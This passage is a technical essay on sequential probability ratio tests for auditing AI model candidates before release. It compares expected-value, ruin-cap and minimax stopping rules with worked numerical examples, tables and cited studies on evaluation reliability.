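The regulator could charge a fee that covers the expected harm, as an insurer would. If the audit in the running example passes one dangerous candidate in a million, that fee is 2 units per candidate. After 1,000 candidates the fund would hold only 2,000 units, which is 0.02% of the loss from one disaster. Insurance works when losses are small compared with the fund and don't all arrive together. Here a single error could ruin the fund, and candidates with a shared flaw may cause several losses at once.

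Fines have a similar limit, because a developer can't pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth 100,000 units, a fine can recover at most 1% of the ten-million-unit loss, and the developer has little financial reason to avoid the other 99%. Payment also can't undo deaths or the publication of a model's weights.

The evaluator should therefore base the acceptance standard on the size of the public's loss or on a cap on the chance of ruin, and use fees only to discourage bad submissions. These two measures are compatible, because an evidence-based contract still deters bad products if the regulator grants no licence when the evidence falls short of that standard.

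Entry fees can lead to catastrophe if having no model is the greater danger. A power-grid operator that charges developers may drive away the only one with a sound repair model. The operator would do better to pay for the audits itself.

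## The three rules applied to the same audit

In the running example, on average one in five of the 20 candidates is dangerous. Each test flags a dangerous candidate 10% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time. The evaluator loses 1 unit for each test, 1,000 units for a false rejection and ten million for a false acceptance. All three rules use an SPRT and differ only in where they place its two limits.

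Suppose the evaluator discards a candidate when the likelihood ratio rises to A and accepts it when the ratio falls to B. Let α be the chance of discarding a sound candidate, β the chance of accepting a dangerous one, and N_s and N_d the average numbers of tests for sound and dangerous candidates. With a prior probability of danger p and a cost per test c, the expected total loss per candidate is

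p × (L_FA × β + c × N_d) + (1 − p) × (L_FR × α + c × N_s).

*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) defines the overall risk of a test in the same way. Wald's approximations, which TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* sets out, connect the limits to the other quantities:

- α ≈ (1 − B) / (A − B)
- β ≈ B × (A − 1) / (A − B)
- N_s ≈ [(1 − α) × ln(1/B) − α × ln A] / 0.0713
- N_d ≈ [(1 − β) × ln A − β × ln(1/B)] / 0.1445

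Each divisor is the average amount by which one test moves the log-likelihood ratio toward the correct limit. The approximations ignore overshoot, as if every audit ended exactly on a limit.

### The expected-value rule

Only two terms of the total loss depend much on B:

0.2 × 10,000,000 × B + 0.8 × ln(1/B) / 0.0713.

The first term is the expected loss from false acceptances, and the second is the cost of testing sound candidates. Their sum is smallest when B = 0.8 / (0.0713 × 2,000,000), or 0.0000056. To reach B, the running total must fall by the logarithm of 1/B, which is 12.09. Each clean test lowers it by 0.0953, so a candidate with no flags needs 126.9 tests, rounded up to 127.

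The same method puts A at about 430, which corresponds to a 99% probability of danger. The true upper threshold is about 98%, because a flag usually pushes the total well past the limit.

A sound candidate then needs 169 tests on average and a dangerous one 42. The expected total loss is 157 units per candidate, made up of 144 for tests, 11 for false acceptances and 2 for false rejections. *Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses* (2007) likewise finds that testing accounts for most of the total loss in efficient procedures that collect results in stages.

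### The cap on ruin

Suppose the evaluator wants at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of accepting any dangerous candidate, even if all 20 are dangerous. Each candidate then gets a limit of 1 in 20 million. The logarithm of 20 million is 16.81, and dividing by 0.0953 gives 176.4, so a clean run takes 177 tests. A sound candidate needs 235 tests on average.

An evaluator who trusts the 20% prior can stop a little earlier. After 162 clean tests, the probability that a candidate is dangerous is just under 1 in 20 million, so the chance that 20 accepted candidates include a dangerous one is below 1 in 1 million.

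### The minimax rule

The evaluator now ignores the prior and minimizes the larger of two totals, one for a sound candidate and one for a dangerous one. Each total adds the cost of testing to the expected loss from a wrong decision. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a survey, describes a weighted sum of test length and error probabilities as the quantity typically minimized in sequential detection.

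Under the expected-value rule, the total is 171 units for a sound candidate and 98 for a dangerous one. The worst case is a sound candidate because sound candidates go through the long audits. To reduce the larger total, the evaluator has to accept candidates sooner, as if dangerous ones were rarer. The best rule for a 5% prior overcorrects, with totals of 148 for a sound candidate and 319 for a dangerous one. At a prior of about 11%, both totals are 160, so this is the least favourable prior. The clean run for that prior is 120 tests.

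| Rule | Clean tests before acceptance | Average tests for a sound candidate | Chance that a dangerous candidate passes | Expected total loss per candidate at a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 127 | 169 | 1 in 179,000 | 157 units |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000,000 for the batch | 177 | 235 | 1 in 20 million | 198 units |
| Minimax | 120 | 159 | 1 in 88,000 | 160 units |

The minimax rule is the least strict of the three, although it is designed for the worst case. Its worst case is no worse for dangerous candidates than for sound ones, because the loss from a false acceptance is finite and a few extra tests make that error very unlikely.

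The choice between the rules matters little here. The cap raises expected loss by about 40 units per candidate above the minimum, while discarding every candidate untested would lose 800. The evaluator could also get the expected-value rule by capping the chance of any false acceptance in a batch of 20 dangerous candidates at about 1 in 9,000.

Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, make a similar point about experiments that compare two versions of a product. They find that choosing between a cost-based rule and an error-limiting one is largely a choice of parameters when the expected loss from each final decision is linear in the probability of the hypothesis, as it is in the running example. The choice of parameters still needs to be justified, because the expected-value rule here allows about 110 times as many false acceptances as the cap.

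### How much overshoot matters

Wald's approximations can be inaccurate when one result carries a lot of evidence. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the targets for the two error rates were 5% and 10%, but the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%. The tests took only 1.6 observations on average, so the last observation usually moved the total evidence far past a stopping limit.

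In the running example, the figures for acceptance are accurate to within a test or two, while those for discarding are rougher.

When one error would be ruinous, the evaluator needs a guaranteed limit on its probability as well as a good approximation. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) points out that the limits Wald recommended, (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), do not guarantee either error rate separately. The cap above uses β as the acceptance limit, which is slightly stricter than β/(1 − α), so overshoot cannot raise the chance of a false acceptance above 1 in 20 million.

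That guarantee does not cover dependent tests. TU Berlin warns that applying the formulas mechanically to dependent results can produce error rates orders of magnitude above their targets. Switching among the three rules would not correct this.

### A test that almost never catches the danger

Suppose instead that a test flags a dangerous candidate once in 10,000 attempts and never flags a sound one. A single flag proves that the candidate is dangerous, but a clean test is almost no evidence that a candidate is sound.

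The evaluator would need about 78,000 clean tests to bring the probability of danger from 20% down to the break-even point. Among plans that accept every candidate with a long enough clean run, the lowest expected loss is about 54,000 units, compared with 800 for discarding the candidate immediately. An evaluator who wants to minimize expected loss should therefore discard every candidate without testing it.

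The weak test is not worth running at any prior. According to QuantEcon, this is true of any test that costs more than the largest expected saving one more test can bring. With the weak test that saving is only 0.1 units, a tenth of the test's cost. In the original example it is at most 90 units, much less than the earlier upper bound of nearly 1,000.

The minimax evaluator also runs no tests. Strictly speaking, this evaluator should accept one candidate in 10,001 at random, which reduces the worst-case loss from 1,000 units to 999.9. But discarding every candidate is almost as good, and a random acceptance would be hard to defend after a disaster.

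Under the cap, the evaluator can accept a model only after a clean run of about 168,000 tests, but doesn't have to run them. Because the tests would cost about 168,000 units, far more than a sound model is worth, an evaluator who satisfies the cap and then considers costs will also discard the candidates. All three rules again lead to nearly the same decision.

The conclusion that testing is pointless depends on the value of a sound model and the price of a test. Testing would reduce the expected loss if a sound model were worth more than about 68,000 units, or if each test cost less than about 0.009 units. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agentic benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. If one unit is $100, the running example values a sound model at only $100,000, and a test would have to cost less than about 90 cents. Short automated prompts can cost less than that,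 but long agentic tasks cannot. Developers of frontier models would also value a sound model much more highly, so testing may be worthwhile for them.

Standard benchmarks use far fewer attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tried each prompt three times and saw no failures in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after roughly 20 to 50 attempts. But if a danger appears once in 10,000 attempts, 50 clean results give an estimated failure rate of zero while lowering the probability of danger only from 20% to 19.9%.

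A weaker test can make the best audit either longer or shorter. If tests never flag sound candidates, the expected-value rule requires a clean run of 21 tests when dangerous candidates fail half of them, 118 when they fail 10% and 536 when they fail 2%. The required run reaches almost 900 tests when dangerous candidates fail about one in 87. Below that failure rate, the evaluator should discard the candidate without testing it. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) finds the same pattern more generally in Wald's model, where decisions are quick when evidence is either very informative or very weak. A short audit may therefore reflect either very good tests or tests too weak to be worth running.

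Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a popular shortcut that misses this distinction. The evaluator stops once the expected loss from the better of the two decisions falls below a fixed tolerance. With the original tests, a tolerance of 15 units also requires 127 clean tests in a row. With the weak test, it requires about 120,000, because the evaluator never compares the cost of more testing with the expected loss it might prevent.

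### Changing which error is ruinous

Suppose the two losses are swapped, so that a false rejection loses ten million units and a false acceptance loses 1,000. With the weak test, the evaluator should then accept every candidate untested. Doing so has an expected loss of 200 units, and testing first would save only 0.02 units on average.

If both errors lose ten million units, neither immediate decision is safe. Accepting an untested candidate has an expected loss of two million units and discarding it one of eight million. One more weak test can now save up to 500 units, so a long audit becomes worthwhile. The evaluator should continue until the expected saving from another test equals its cost:

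p × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1.

This happens when the probability of danger p has fallen to 1 in 1,000, after about 55,200 clean tests. A dangerous candidate still has a 0.4% chance of passing, so an average batch has a 1.6% chance of at least one false acceptance.

The table compares the best decisions under the expected-value rule, with the expected total loss per candidate in brackets.

| Ruinous error | Original tests | Weak test |
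|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Accept after 127 clean tests (157 units) | Discard untested (800 units) |
| False rejection | Accept after 29 clean tests (65 units) | Accept untested (200 units) |
| Both | Accept after 127 clean tests (170 units) | Accept after about 55,200 clean tests (54,200 units) |

With the original tests, protection against the second ruinous error adds only 13 units. The evaluator mainly has to be slower to discard a candidate, waiting for seven flags in a row at the start of an audit. The power-grid operator should therefore look for a more informative test before debating which rule to use.

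When both errors are ruinous and the test is weak, the minimax rule requires about 54,200 clean tests, almost the same as the 55,200 under the expected-value rule. The least favourable prior is 18%, close to the assumed 20%. The cap requires about 168,000 clean tests. At one test per second, that takes almost two days, compared with about 15 hours under the expected-value rule. An operator who has the time and budget may reasonably prefer the cap, because a 1.6% chance of losing the grid is hard to accept.

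### Which input matters most

The next table gives the number of clean tests a candidate needs under each rule. It starts from the original example with a ruinous false acceptance and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected value | Cap | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 177 | 120 |
| Prior probability of danger 1% | 93 | 177 | 120 |
| Prior probability of danger 50% | 141 | 177 | 120 |
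| Each test costs 0.1 units | 151 | 177 | 143 |
| Each test costs 2 units | 120 | 177 | 113 |
| Sound candidates fail 2% of tests | 138 | 198 | 131 |
| Dangerous candidates fail 5% of tests | 267 | 408 | 252 |

The flag rate of dangerous candidates matters most under every rule. Halving it more than doubles the clean run each rule requires. Even a large change in the prior affects only the expected-value rule, and by much less. A table from the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* shows the same effect of the flag rate for much looser error limits of 5% and 10%. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate takes 55 tests if all are clean, and 81 on average if the true rate is 1%. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes 222 tests if all are clean, and 639 on average.

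Overestimating this rate is also dangerous. Suppose the evaluator designs the audit for dangerous candidates that fail 10% of tests, but one of them fails only 4%. By Wald's approximations, the chance of accepting that candidate is about 32% under the expected-value rule, 36% under minimax and 25% under the cap, even though the cap was set at 1 in 20 million.

A robust audit avoids this problem by assuming the lowest plausible flag rate. If that rate is 4%, the expected-value rule requires a longer clean run, about 346 tests. Using 200 extra tests this way is much better than using them to tighten the cap, which would leave the mistaken assumption in place.

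Some evaluators can't name a lowest rate because they don't know what kinds of failure to expect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule for this situation. It assumes that a developer can repair known failures or prepare for them, and estimates the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind. After each test, the method gives an upper limit on this chance, and the developer stops when the limit is low enough. The guarantee on the limit holds whenever the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate designed for a single look at the data.

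The method needs no prior and no assumed flag rate, but if the system never fails in testing, the clean run must be at least as long as the usual calculation requires. The limit also counts all new failures equally, whatever their consequences. The method suits a coding agent whose new mistakes the developer can repair after they appear. If the first new failure could be catastrophic, the developer still needs one of the three rules to decide how low to set the limit.

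### Choosing between the rules

If the audit has a deadline, each rule also needs a way to decide when time runs out. According to TU Berlin, engineers usually set a maximum number of tests and, if the audit reaches it, decide by whether the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is above or below a midpoint, typically zero. This limit normally has little effect if it is at least twice the average number of tests. For the expected-value rule, twice the average is about 340 tests.

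An evaluator who runs out of time should use the break-even probability, or the cap if that is stricter, rather than the midpoint of zero. At zero, the tests have provided no net evidence, so in the running example the probability of danger is still 20% and accepting the candidate has an expected loss of two million units.

The table sets out what the evaluator has to know for each rule, where the rule fails and when it is a good choice.

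| Rule | What the evaluator needs to know | Where it fails | When it suits an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Flag rates, a prior, both losses and the cost of a test | The loss has no upper limit, or the answer depends on a prior nobody can defend | People can roughly agree on the losses, and time allows enough tests to cover the plausible priors |
| Cap on ruin | Flag rates, an acceptable chance of ruin and the number of decisions it covers | Both choices exceed their caps, or a loose cap ends testing while more tests would still be worthwhile | One error is ruinous, the other choice is safe, and the evaluator must answer for many releases |
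| Minimax | The possible flag rates, both losses and the cost of a test | The worst case is implausible, or a weak test leaves little to do except decide at random | Nobody can defend a prior, but people agree on which states are possible |
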